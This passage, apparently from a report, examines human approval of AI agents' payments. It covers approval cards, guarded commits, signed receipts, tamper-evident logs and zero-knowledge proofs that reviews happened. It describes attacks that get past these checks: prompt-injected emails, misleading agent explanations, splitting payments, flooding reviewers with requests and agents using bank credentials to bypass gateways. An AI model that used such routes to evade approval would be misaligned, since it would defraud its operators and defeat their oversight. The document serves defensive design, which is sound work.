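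The card made no difference to a second simulated approver, which accepted the agent's text as true whenever any was visible. The attacks still succeeded 54% of the time because ASU's card includes the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%. For payments, the company could put the agent's assumptions and failed searches in the evidence packet and keep them off the final approval card.

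Showing too little on the card also lets more attacks through. A third simulated approver looked only at the most prominent details and missed some differences. Even when the agent described its actions honestly, this approver let through 20% of attacks with a card that showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card. For example, an injected email might contain harmful text or an extra recipient that the shorter card doesn't show.

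With language models as approvers, the trusted card raised the share of attacks refused from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals happened because messages in the test contained placeholder text, and the models objected that it was not the real report. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. Unlike the gullible simulated approver, the models did no worse when they could see the agent's explanation.

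### Second devices, standing approvals and floods

Signing on a separate phone added no measurable benefit in the experiments. A trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature, gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the card version had no standing approvals. The experiments never tampered with the computer's display, so they could not have shown the phone's main benefit. A phone is worthwhile if malicious software might control the computer, or if the company must later prove to someone else that the reviewer approved.

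*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second device. The web browser reads the real recipient and amount from the form that the agent is about to submit, and shows them on a card in its own frame, which the web page cannot alter. It checks the action again just before sending it. On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. A simulated person gave the confirmations here too.

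Standing approvals had mixed effects in ASU. Ticking "allow similar" lets later actions change only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text. The recipient and account stay fixed, and the number of uses is limited. When the simulated approver sometimes missed a changed recipient, this option cut the success rate of the attack that stretched a standing approval to cover other actions from 20% to zero. When the approver often clicked without reading, the option raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later actions. A standing approval for the monthly rent therefore makes sense only if the first review is careful.

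To limit floods of approval requests, ASU allows one waiting request per session and three per reviewer, merges duplicates, accepts at most six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. A flood always got an approval from the simulated reviewer without these limits, and still did 45% to 60% of the time with them.

A short calculation shows why three chances are so many. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad request with probability q, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in three attempts is

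1 − (1 − q)³.

For q = 20%, this is 49%. To keep it below 5%, q must be under 1.7%, and few reviewers in the studies so far come close to that. Because the number of attempts matters so much, the company could stop an agent after its first refused payment to a new account until someone finds out why it requested the payment. This would be too strict for a coding agent, whose users often refuse harmless commands.

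An agent could also avoid asking for approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. ASU counters this by requiring fresh approval when a user's actions pass a combined limit, by default five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes. The paying company sends about 42 payments every ten minutes in an eight-hour day, so it would need a different limit, perhaps a daily total for each supplier.

### Guarded commits

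All of this fails if the agent can bypass the gateway, for example by using the password to the company's bank account to make a payment directly. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists several incidents in which agents or the programs around them could read such credentials. In one, from 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for them. Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in secure hardware outside the agent's process, but has not yet built the full system.

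Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a programmer who approved a change to shared code typically also held the login needed to merge it, which tied the approval to the action. Now an agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge it without the reviewer's approval.

Their design gives the credential for the irreversible action only to a small program called the commit adapter. They call this credential confinement. A company can enforce it by issuing short-lived keys for one transaction, by blocking the agent's network access to the bank, or by running the agent in a sandbox that cannot reach the key. Before the adapter acts, it looks up the decision in a ledger, a record to which the system can add entries but from which it cannot remove any. It then checks four conditions:

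1. **The run passed through the required review.** The workflow's plan might demand a fraud specialist for any changed bank account. An approval by an ordinary reviewer, or one from a different branch of the plan, does not count.
2. **The policy is unchanged.** The decision must rest on the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
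3. **The item is identical.** The payment must have the hash in the approval record. If the reviewer edits it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result. This would have saved the corrected account number at the start of this section.
4. **Any reuse of an earlier decision is valid.** The case must match the earlier one under the same policy, and the earlier reviewer must still have the necessary authority. The system writes a new record that leads back to a human decision or an authorised rule.

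If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried to reconstruct such records from 271,035 traces of past work: 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 machine translations of Wikipedia sections and 1,447 writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases with a stored item, replaying the trace gave the same hash. This shows that the records can identify what people reviewed, but it doesn't show that the adapter would stop a bad action.

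The replay is more informative about reusing decisions. For code changes, only 0.9% of reviews matched an earlier case closely enough to skip. For writing suggestions, 72% did, but in about 38% of those the earlier decision differed from the person's actual decision. Matching was based only on the preceding text and the type of prompt, and people may accept one suggestion and reject the next in the same place. A payment system that matched only on supplier and amount could make a much costlier mistake by treating a payment to a new account as already approved.

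For translations, the researchers also tried a rule that skipped review of short, low-risk passages. The rule's decision differed from the human one in about 63% of the extra cases it let through. The ledger showed which rule was responsible. Not every difference was an error, because people often edit translations for style, but the rule was clearly too broad.

The researchers did not test any of this in a working deployment. The traces contained no proof of any reviewer's authority, so the researchers invented that proof for one check. They tested the first condition on 999 artificial plans, where the software made no mistakes, and did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter.

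### When the result is not what the reviewer approved

Even an exact request can have unexpected results. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The database makes that change but also creates a notification because of an automatic rule that nobody mentioned. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the changes in a provisional state and compares them with the list that the company approved. It makes the changes permanent if they match the list and reverses them if they differ. If it can't confirm that it has detected every change, it stops.

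On 12 business tasks with approved results fixed in advance, EffectMatch let every correct run through and rejected the faulty results in all 39 combinations of task and fault. It also ties an approval to the current facts, so the approval lapses if, for example, the company blocks the supplier after the review. The method works best for records in the company's own database. A bank transfer has no provisional state to inspect, so the company must check it before the money leaves.

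If the connection drops before the gateway confirms the 48,000 euro payment, the software can't tell whether the payment went through. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats this outcome as unknown rather than failed. The software must look up the original payment by its reference number. If it asked for a new approval instead, even a careful reviewer could approve the second payment because it would look correct. The supplier would then receive 96,000 euros if the first payment had gone through.

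### What each design trusts and what it leaves to the reviewer

ASU and guarded commits both treat the agent as untrusted, but they rely on different components instead. ASU relies on the gateway, the approval page and the reviewer's phone. An attacker who took over the gateway could use its credentials to make a payment without asking the reviewer, but could not forge the reviewer's signature. The payment would then have no valid approval, although an attacker who also controlled the approval page might trick the reviewer into signing one.

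Guarded commits rely on the adapter, the ledger and two programs that manage the transaction and check its plan. Anyone who controls one of these can defeat the guarantee. The design doesn't require a signature from the reviewer's own device, so someone who controlled the ledger could enter an approval that nobody gave. Unlike ASU's signature, though, it covers whether the right kind of reviewer decided, under which policy and on what evidence. The two would work well together, with the phone's signature as part of the ledger record. A company that can't build both should start by taking the bank credential away from the agent, because neither design works while the agent holds it.

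The designs also leave the reviewer with different work. ASU describes the action exactly, but the reviewer must find out whether it is right. Guarded commits preserve the evidence the reviewer saw, but someone still has to choose that evidence, and the adapter cannot check whether it was complete or whether anybody read it. If the reviewer believed the forged letter, either system would make the approved payment to the criminal's account, unchanged and only once. The bank might still notice the fraud, because euro-area banks have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers.

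## Signed records and tamper-evident logs

Months after the 48,000 euro payment, an auditor may ask whether anyone reviewed it. The reviewer's signature ties an approval to the payment, but it doesn't record why the system escalated the case, what evidence the reviewer had or how long the review lasted. A receipt is a signed record of an action, the decision on it and who decided. It can also include those missing details.

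### What a receipt should contain

| Field | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Hash of the action | Whether the bank paid the amount and account that the reviewer approved |
| Hash of the evidence packet | Whether the packet the company produces now is the one it gave the reviewer |
| Trigger | Which rule sent the payment to a person |
| Policy version | Whether the rules in force that day required a review |
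| Reviewer's credential | Whether the key belonged to someone authorised to approve new bank accounts |
| Decision and reasons | Whether "supplier confirmed by phone" fits the company's call records |
| Times of escalation, opening and decision | The longest the review can have lasted, and whether it came before the payment |
| Outcome | Whether approved payments went out once and rejected ones not at all |

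The hashes are useful only while the company keeps the originals. If it deletes the packet, nobody can tell from the hash whether the old account number was on the screen.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run. Each receipt must contain the action and its details, the session's context, the identities involved, the decision and the policy that produced it, and the outcome. If a person approved the action, the receipt must also contain the approver's identity, decision and time. The specification lists no field for the policy's version, the packet shown to the reviewer, or the time the reviewer opened the case. The context field holds what the system had gathered, which may be much more than the reviewer saw. Without the opening time, an auditor can't separate the time spent on the review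 from the wait before it.

Rejected and expired requests need receipts too. Mih (2026) points out in *Agent Action Capsules* that a log of only successful actions cannot prove that the checks ever stopped anything.

### Linking the entries

A signature protects a single receipt, but someone could delete that receipt without affecting the signatures on the others. Errico requires a signature on every receipt but treats the linking of stored receipts as future research.

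The simplest way to link log entries is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 56 records that a reviewer approved the 48,000 euros, and the company later changes "approved" to "rejected". The hash of entry 56 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 57. The company could update that copy, but this would change the hash of entry 57, so it would have to rewrite every later entry too. If the company controls the log and the signing keys, it can do this in seconds. An auditor who had noted the hash of the last entry before the change would still detect it, because the rewritten chain would end in a different hash.

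To check an old entry against that last hash, the auditor has to recompute the chain from the old entry onwards. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Entries that each hash covers |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
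| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Single entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes, one each for entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash for entry 4 to get the hash for 3–4. Combining that with the hash for 1–2 gives the hash for 1–4, and combining that with the hash for 5–8 gives the root. If this matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log when the company produced that root.

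Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), or about two years of the company's payments, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Checking the oldest entry in a hash chain of the same length would take over a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes.

The company has to publish each root, or give it to someone it doesn't control, before it has any reason to change the entries. If the auditor got the root from the company at the same time as the proof, the company could alter an entry, rebuild the tree and supply a new root that matches.

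The company could also equivocate, which means keeping two versions of the log and giving one root to its auditor and another to its insurer. The auditor and insurer would discover this only by comparing roots. Some public logs have independent witnesses sign each root. These logs can also supply consistency proofs, which show that a later tree contains the earlier one unchanged. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a proposed receipt format, warns that a proof of inclusion alone does not rule out equivocation, so somebody has to keep checking that the log gives everyone the same history.

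### Escalations that nobody recorded

Hashes and signatures protect only the entries that were recorded. If a company fails to record an escalation, every signature in its log could still be valid. Toraman therefore forbids software that checks records from treating them as complete just because it found no fault in them.

One remedy is to require a log entry before the process can continue. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs the agent's authorisation and publishes it to an append-only log before the agent starts. The company's gateway could do something similar for each escalation. It would record that the case is open before alerting the reviewer, and release the payment only after the log confirms that it holds the decision. An auditor could then find any case that was opened but never decided. However, these payments would stop whenever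 the log was unavailable.

Sequence numbers reveal entries missing from the middle of a log. If a day's reviews are numbered 1 to 180 and number 97 is absent, the auditor can ask why. But if the company instead removes the last five, numbers 1 to 175 still form an unbroken series. To detect this, the auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the latest number and hash at a given moment. The auditor should get each checkpoint when the company makes it, because a company that hides reviews can also hide the checkpoint that would expose them.

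Numbering cases doesn't help if the escalation rule failed and a case never received a number. The company therefore also needs receipts for the payments it lets through without review, as Errico's specification requires. If those receipts record the facts the rules depend on, an auditor can rerun the rules on all 2,000 payments and find any that should have gone to a reviewer.

The agent might also have made payments that bypassed the gateway and left no receipt. To find them, the auditor can compare the log with a record that the company doesn't control, such as a statement obtained directly from the bank. If the statement lists 2,000 transfers and the log has 1,999 payments, one is missing from the log. Earlier statements show which accounts are new. If 14 transfers went to new accounts and the log contains 13 reviews of new accounts, one payment was not reviewed.

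The bank statement is also incomplete. It may show a batch of payments as one total, and it doesn't record the agent's confidence, so an auditor can't use it to check whether low confidence should have sent a payment to a reviewer. It omits payments that reviewers rejected, so a company could hide how often its reviewers block honest suppliers, though complaints from unpaid suppliers might expose this. Similarly, an insurer's auditor could compare the log of refused claims with the claims that patients say they sent.

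If someone else runs the log, they can omit entries too. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of a log that holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, each of which passes every check. The paper suggests three solutions: the log's operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete, the user could download the whole log and search it, or services could send every receipt to several independent logs.

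### Who should sign

The agent's operator, the reviewer and the service that receives the agent's request each know different things about the payment.

| Signer | What they can confirm | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the paying company) | Which rule applied, what the packet contained and when the review took place | Whether its account of its own conduct is honest |
| Reviewer | That their key approved this exact payment | Whether the payment went out as approved |
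| Receiving service (the bank) | What payment instruction arrived and what the bank did with it | Whether anyone reviewed it |

*Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) argues that a record is weak evidence if the operator can edit it without detection. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) addresses this by having an independent party hold the records. That makes later edits detectable, but the operator could still have entered false information to begin with.

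A receipt that only the operator signs is particularly weak evidence of approval because, as Toraman notes, the approver's name is just text that the signer chose to enter. *EP Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) instead requires a named person to sign the exact action, and each signature is valid for only one use. This is stronger evidence, as long as the company's IT department can't sign with the reviewer's key.

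Figuera argues that the receiving service should write the record, because it takes part in the event but is independent of the agent and its operator. The paper compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the location of a lost tag that has no internet connection. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent presents a token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt containing the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it to a public log. An attacker who controls the agent and its operator's systems can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

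Figuera's comparison table shows no receiver signature for any of the seven other designs, but the paper describes one of them, Signet, as having the receiving server sign its responses. Receiver signatures may therefore be less new than the table suggests.

A more serious practical problem, which Figuera acknowledges, is that no services have adopted Sello and they currently have little reason to. A dishonest service could also collude with the operator, and an agent that acts without calling any participating service leaves no receipts. Figuera suggests having chosen services issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a gap in them would be suspicious, but the operator might block these receipts as well.

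Sello protects an agent's owner from a dishonest operator. The paying company is both owner and operator, so an outside auditor would depend on it to decrypt the bank's receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, which would solve this, but has not built that version. For payments, a statement straight from the bank already provides much of the benefit of receiver signatures. The signatures would add more where the receiving service sends no such statement, such as a website where an agent changes someone's account settings.

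None of the three can prove the whole sequence from escalation to payment. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and the service each record their own part, with shared identifiers to connect the records. The company could do this by having its gateway sign the trigger and packet, the reviewer sign the decision, and the bank confirm the transfer. An auditor should still ask who controls each key, since two signatures aren't independent evidence if the same manager can use both keys.

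### Standards for receipts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026, the IETF published the group's main standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The standard generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

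Under SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its registration rules. It then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed proof that the log contains it. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", whereas a receipt for a payment review would be the signed statement.

The standard is general enough to cover agents, but its examples come from software supply chains and it doesn't define the fields for a human review. Many people are trying to fill that gap. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related drafts, about half of them on AI systems or agents. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato), a draft not on that list, also builds on SCITT and is meant to show regulators that an agent's sessions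 followed the rules for human escalation. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format outside SCITT.

Individuals can submit such drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and the drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. The working group had not adopted any of the 39. As of August, Toraman's format had no published demonstration of registration with an outside log. A company that builds on one of these formats now may have to change it later, but it can start signing its receipts and sending its auditor a root every day without waiting for a standard.

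### What a valid record proves

If every check succeeds, the auditor knows that a particular key signed a particular hash, what position it has in the log, and that it existed by the time the log recorded it. The log's order may differ from the order of signing, because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, an issuer may sign statements in one order and register them in another.

The signer's own timestamp proves little about when the review took place. If the agent sent the money at 9:00 a.m., a reviewer could sign an approval at 2:00 p.m. and date it 8:50 a.m. The log's timestamp is better evidence, assuming it hasn't been falsified, because it gives the latest time the approval could have been signed. It proves that the review came first only if the log recorded the approval before the bank received the payment. A root that the company sends its auditor once a day can't show that a review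 came before a payment made the same day.

The record also doesn't prove that a person held the key. Toraman notes that linking a key to a named person depends on how the company enrolled that person, and that no later check can show that they read or understood what was on the screen. Errico treats human approvers as only partly trusted, because no gateway can stop someone from deceiving or coercing them.

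A good receipt gives partial evidence on five of the six conditions for a meaningful review. The packet shows what information was available, the times put an upper limit on how long the review could have lasted and help show whether it came before the payment, and the credential can point to records of the reviewer's training and authority. The receipt gives almost no evidence of independence, since a reviewer who fears a manager's reaction produces the same signature as one who decides freely.

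Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused, and could still have produced a valid signature for every one. Logged times for when each claim was opened and decided would have shown how fast they were working, but only if somebody had checked those records.

### Privacy and false reassurance

Detailed receipts show how long each employee spent on every case and what they decided. At an insurer, the receipts may also reveal patients' illnesses. An append-only log makes the privacy problem worse because the company cannot later remove personal details from it.

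The usual solution is to keep the details elsewhere and put only hashes in the log. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) takes this approach with a ledger that stores only cryptographic commitments to the content of agents' interactions. But a plain hash doesn't hide something easy to guess. Suppose someone knows the supplier, the account and the format of the entry, but not the amount. There are only 10 million possible amounts up to 100,000 euros, counting cents, and a laptop can hash them all and find the match in seconds. Adding a long secret random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this. If the company later deletes the details and the random value, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the payment.

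The pattern of entries in a log can reveal information even when their content is encrypted. Sello encrypts the content of its receipts but leaves visible which service signed each one and which token the agent used, so an outsider could count how often an agent used its bank.

Checking completeness can also conflict with privacy. With Toraman's format, an auditor can check a single receipt by itself, but looking for gaps requires the whole chain from its first entry, including the records of every other action. A Merkle proof needs only one entry and a few hashes, but it can't show that nothing is missing. Zero-knowledge proofs could ease this conflict.

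A complete log can also make a nominal review look sound. Suppose the company escalates 300 payments a day and logs a valid signature and a reason for each. An insurer might find this reassuring even if the reviewers stop only 14% of frauds. Green's objection to oversight rules applies here too, because the company could get credit for a safeguard that barely works. If the log required more fields, reviewers might just choose "checked with supplier" from a menu without checking.

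The company should therefore report the catch rate from planted cases alongside the log. It could register a hash of the list of planted cases before each test, so it can't later drop the ones its reviewers missed. The receipts can also protect the reviewers. If a fraud gets through and the packet on record didn't contain the old account number, the reviewer can show that the company never supplied it.

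## Zero-knowledge proofs that review took place

An insurance regulator may want assurance that a person reviewed every claim an insurer's agent proposed to refuse, but reading the log would expose thousands of patients' diagnoses. A large customer of the company whose agent pays suppliers may want the same assurance about those payments, but that log contains other firms' prices and account numbers. The company may also want to hide its escalation rules from criminals.

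A zero-knowledge proof proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. An insurer could use one to show a regulator that every required review has a valid approval, without disclosing any insurance claims.

American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with a standard illustration. A cave has two passages, A and B, which meet at a locked door. Peggy says she knows the door's password, and Victor wants to be sure she does without hearing the password. Peggy enters by either passage while Victor waits where he can't see her. He then calls out the passage she should return by. If she knows the password, she can always obey, going through the door when necessary. If she doesn't, she can obey only when she happened to choose the passage he names, which is half the time. Her chance of getting through 20 rounds by luck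 is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

The illustration has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier. Peggy passes every round.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, a cheating prover almost never convinces the verifier.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

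Victor learns nothing else from the rounds. If he filmed them, he could make a film that looks the same with a friend who doesn't know the password, by deleting every round in which the friend comes out of the wrong passage. Since he can make this second film without the password, the real one can't help him work the password out. Cryptographers likewise call a proof zero-knowledge if anyone could simulate what the verifier sees without having the secret.

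Many modern systems compute the challenges from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones. This produces a single file that anyone can check later, so an auditor doesn't need to take part in 20 rounds for each log.

### The statement to be proved

The company would have to prove this about a day's payments:

*For every entry in the log with this published root whose risk score reaches the threshold in this committed policy, there is an approval of that action's hash, signed before execution by a key on the list of authorised reviewers.*

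The root is the single hash that fixes the whole log. A commitment does the same for the policy: it is a value, such as a hash of the policy and a long random number, that fixes the policy without revealing it. In symbols, the statement says that for every entry i from 1 to N,

if sᵢ ≥ t, then some key kᵢ on the list and some signature σᵢ satisfy Verify(kᵢ, ("approve", hᵢ, aᵢ), σᵢ) = 1 and aᵢ < eᵢ.

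Here sᵢ is the payment's risk score, t the threshold, hᵢ the payment's hash, aᵢ the time of the approval and eᵢ the time the payment went out. Verify is the signature check, which returns 1 for a valid signature. The signed message includes the word "approve" because reviewers sign rejections too.

| The auditor has | The company keeps hidden |
|---|---|
| The log's root and the number of entries, N | Every amount, account and risk score |
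| A commitment to the policy | The threshold and the other rules |
| A commitment to the list of reviewers' keys | Who approved which payment |
| The proof | The signatures and times |

The auditor first checks that the root is the one the company sent at the time, and that the two commitments match the policy and the list in force that day. The auditor then runs a program that checks the proof against these public values. If someone has changed any of the values, the check fails.

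If it succeeds, the auditor learns that the statement is true, but not whether the 48,000 euro payment exists or how many payments needed a review. Not knowing how many needed a review is a weakness, because if the company set the threshold above the highest possible score, no payment would need one and the statement would be true of any log.

Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) describe the same problem in *ERC-8354*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. The standard lets an agent prove that a secret policy permitted its action, but they warn that a policy of allowing everything also produces valid proofs. They propose showing the policy confidentially to an auditor, who can hash it and compare the result with the commitment. The paying company could also publish the number of reviews its policy required. An auditor would find 180 out of 2,000 plausible, but would ask why if there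 were none.

If the proof takes the risk score from the log, the company can enter a low score for any payment it doesn't want to review. The proof should instead show that the score was calculated correctly from the payment's details, as Fatonie and colleagues require for their allow-or-deny decision. This is easy for a rule such as "over 10,000 euros, or a new account", but currently impractical if a language model produces the score. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) cites a time of about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 2,000 payments would take nearly three weeks of computing.

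### A valid proof about a false log

If the company leaves the 48,000 euro payment out of the log, the proof is still valid, although comparing the count N with the bank statement would reveal the omission. If the company logs the payment but falsely records the account as unchanged, the count is correct, the score is low and the proof is still valid. Neither proof is evidence that someone reviewed the payment.

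A proof shows that the statement holds for the values the company committed to, but those values may differ from the ones in the system they came from. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

Hiding the data can make a false log harder to detect. Someone reading the entries might recognise a supplier that changed banks last week, or see that one reviewer approved 30 payments in the same minute. An auditor who receives only a proof cannot notice either.

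Gopalakrishna proposes a partial remedy that uses an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program running inside it. The enclave reads the value and commits to it. Its signed statement includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof includes a hash of the signed statement, so nobody can pair either one with a substitute. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock signing authority, which provides no security. Even a real enclave would certify only which program read the data, not that the data was right, so it would need its own encrypted connection to the original source, such as the bank.

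### When correctness depends on someone's judgment

The payment statement is about signatures, but an auditor might prefer proof that the reviewers' decisions were correct. A result from October 2026 limits what such a proof can do. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is sound, and the employee wants to keep the records private. But checking the conclusion requires a physician's judgment of those records.

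Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician as an oracle, an outside source that answers questions but whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A laboratory test is another oracle. They prove that there is no general method for proving, in zero knowledge, every conclusion that depends on an oracle's answers, even if the verifier is allowed much more time than the original computation took.

The proof uses a large table, which they compare to drug discovery. Each row is a possible molecule and each column is a test. Someone claims to know a molecule that passes every test and wants to keep its structure secret. This is a tiny version with four molecules and two tests:

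| Molecule | Real results | Results a cheat pretends to have |
|---|---|---|
| A | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| B | pass, fail | pass, fail |
| C | fail, fail | **pass, pass** |
| D | pass, fail | pass, fail |

No molecule actually passes both tests. The cheating prover picks molecule C at random and runs the honest prover's software on false results in which C passes. The software then sends the verifier exactly the messages it would send if C had passed. The verifier can detect the cheating only by looking up C's real results, which requires knowing that the molecule is C. So either the cheating prover can fool the verifier, or the verifier learns the secret.

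In the full argument, the table has 2ᵐ rows for m tests. With 100 tests, nobody could search it for a row of passes, so a verifier who ends up with one must have learned it from the prover. This rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but not enough to reconstruct it or find another molecule that passes. The impossibility also applies to debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

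Chiesa and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, where every answer is an independent random bit, fixed in advance. Physicians' opinions are not random, and some questions about them may have a structure that allows a private check. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every case, so methods for particular cases may still exist.

The obstacle disappears if the oracle, here the physician, signs each question together with its answer. The prover keeps the signed answers and shows in zero knowledge that the signatures are valid and that the conclusion follows from the answers. The verifier never has to ask the physician anything, so it never has to see the records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation of this kind, assuming that collision-resistant hash functions exist (functions for which nobody can in practice find two inputs with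 the same hash). The proof is also quick to check. However, everyone has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key safe.

The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out proofs about reviews that people have already signed. A computer can check from the signature whether a listed reviewer signed an approval of the 48,000 euro payment. Whether a competent reviewer would have approved it is a question for an oracle, and there is no general way to prove the answer privately unless someone has signed it. A signed answer settles the question only as far as the auditor trusts the signer, because a physician can sign "fit to work" without opening the records and the prover can still produce a valid proof from that signature.

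### Working prototypes

Developers have built zero-knowledge proofs for AI agents, mostly to show that an action followed the rules. In Gopalakrishna's system, one agent proves to another that a client's order is within a limit. In the example, the limit is $10 million and the secret order is for $7.35 million. The first agent sends a commitment to the order amount. The checking software can combine this with the public limit to get a commitment to the difference, $2.65 million, without learning either hidden number. The first agent then proves that neither number is negative, which is possible only if the order is within the limit. In tests, the software rejected altered proofs and proofs reused for a different order.

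*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a way to prove that an agent's request satisfies a policy without revealing the agent's plan, its secret key or the attributes that entitle it to act. The verifier sees the agent's identifier, a hash of the plan, a one-time number and the time. The researchers stress that a proof of authorisation does not show that the agent then did what it had permission to do.

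| Prototype | What it proves | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | A hidden amount is within a limit | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A hidden plan satisfies a policy | 805 bytes | 352 ms | 309 ms |

The times are not directly comparable, because the second pair includes starting up the program and the two teams used different computers. They also give little indication of how much computation the payment statement would need. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's proof covers 531 elementary equations. Proving a single hash with SHA-256, the most common hash function, usually takes more than 20,000 equations, and the payment log has at least 2,000 hashes and 180 signatures. Hash functions designed for these proofs need only a few hundred equations per hash. The company needs just one proof a day, which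 it could compute overnight. American Express likewise considers the technology better suited to batch audits than to decisions an agent must make in real time.

The choice of proof system affects whom the auditor has to trust. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use a type that requires a one-time setup, in which the participants generate secret values that they must then destroy. If the company ran the setup alone and kept the secrets, it could forge proofs of false statements. When several parties run it together, one honest participant is enough to prevent this, so the auditor should take part. STARKs, another type, need no such setup. Their proofs are tens or hundreds of kilobytes, compared with about 200 bytes for the most compact kind, but that hardly matters for a file the company sends once a day.

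Other projects are at an earlier stage. *AgentProof*, by the programmer dvelton, demonstrates a proof that an agent's log complied with a policy the verifier never sees. Under *ERC-8150*, another proposal for Ethereum, a user signs a batch of payments, and the agent must prove that its transactions match the batch before any money moves.

None of these systems proves that people reviewed an agent's decisions. *ERC-8150* comes closest because it starts from a user's signature, but that signature records what the user asked for rather than a review of a doubtful action. As of early December 2026, no published system appears to prove in zero knowledge that required human reviews of an AI agent took place. Most companies also lack the records such a proof would need, because none of the agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues examined produces an approval that an outsider can verify.

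The nearest precedent concerns American judges. Police and prosecutors need a court order to get certain data about a suspect from a technology company, and judges often keep these orders secret so that the suspect does not find out. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests for data from American law enforcement. That year, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

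*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to make court-ordered requests for companies' data accountable to the public. The judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger. The investigators post a commitment to the request they send to the company and prove in zero knowledge that the request is consistent with the order. The courts can also calculate joint statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing any one court's figures.

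The judge acts much like a human reviewer and the investigators much like an agent, so a company could adapt the design to agents. The adapted version would have the same limits. The proof shows that the investigators stayed within the order, but not how carefully the judge read their application. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that the ledger matches what happened. At the time, MIT News described the system as a proof of concept and reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

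### Cheaper ways to check confidential reviews

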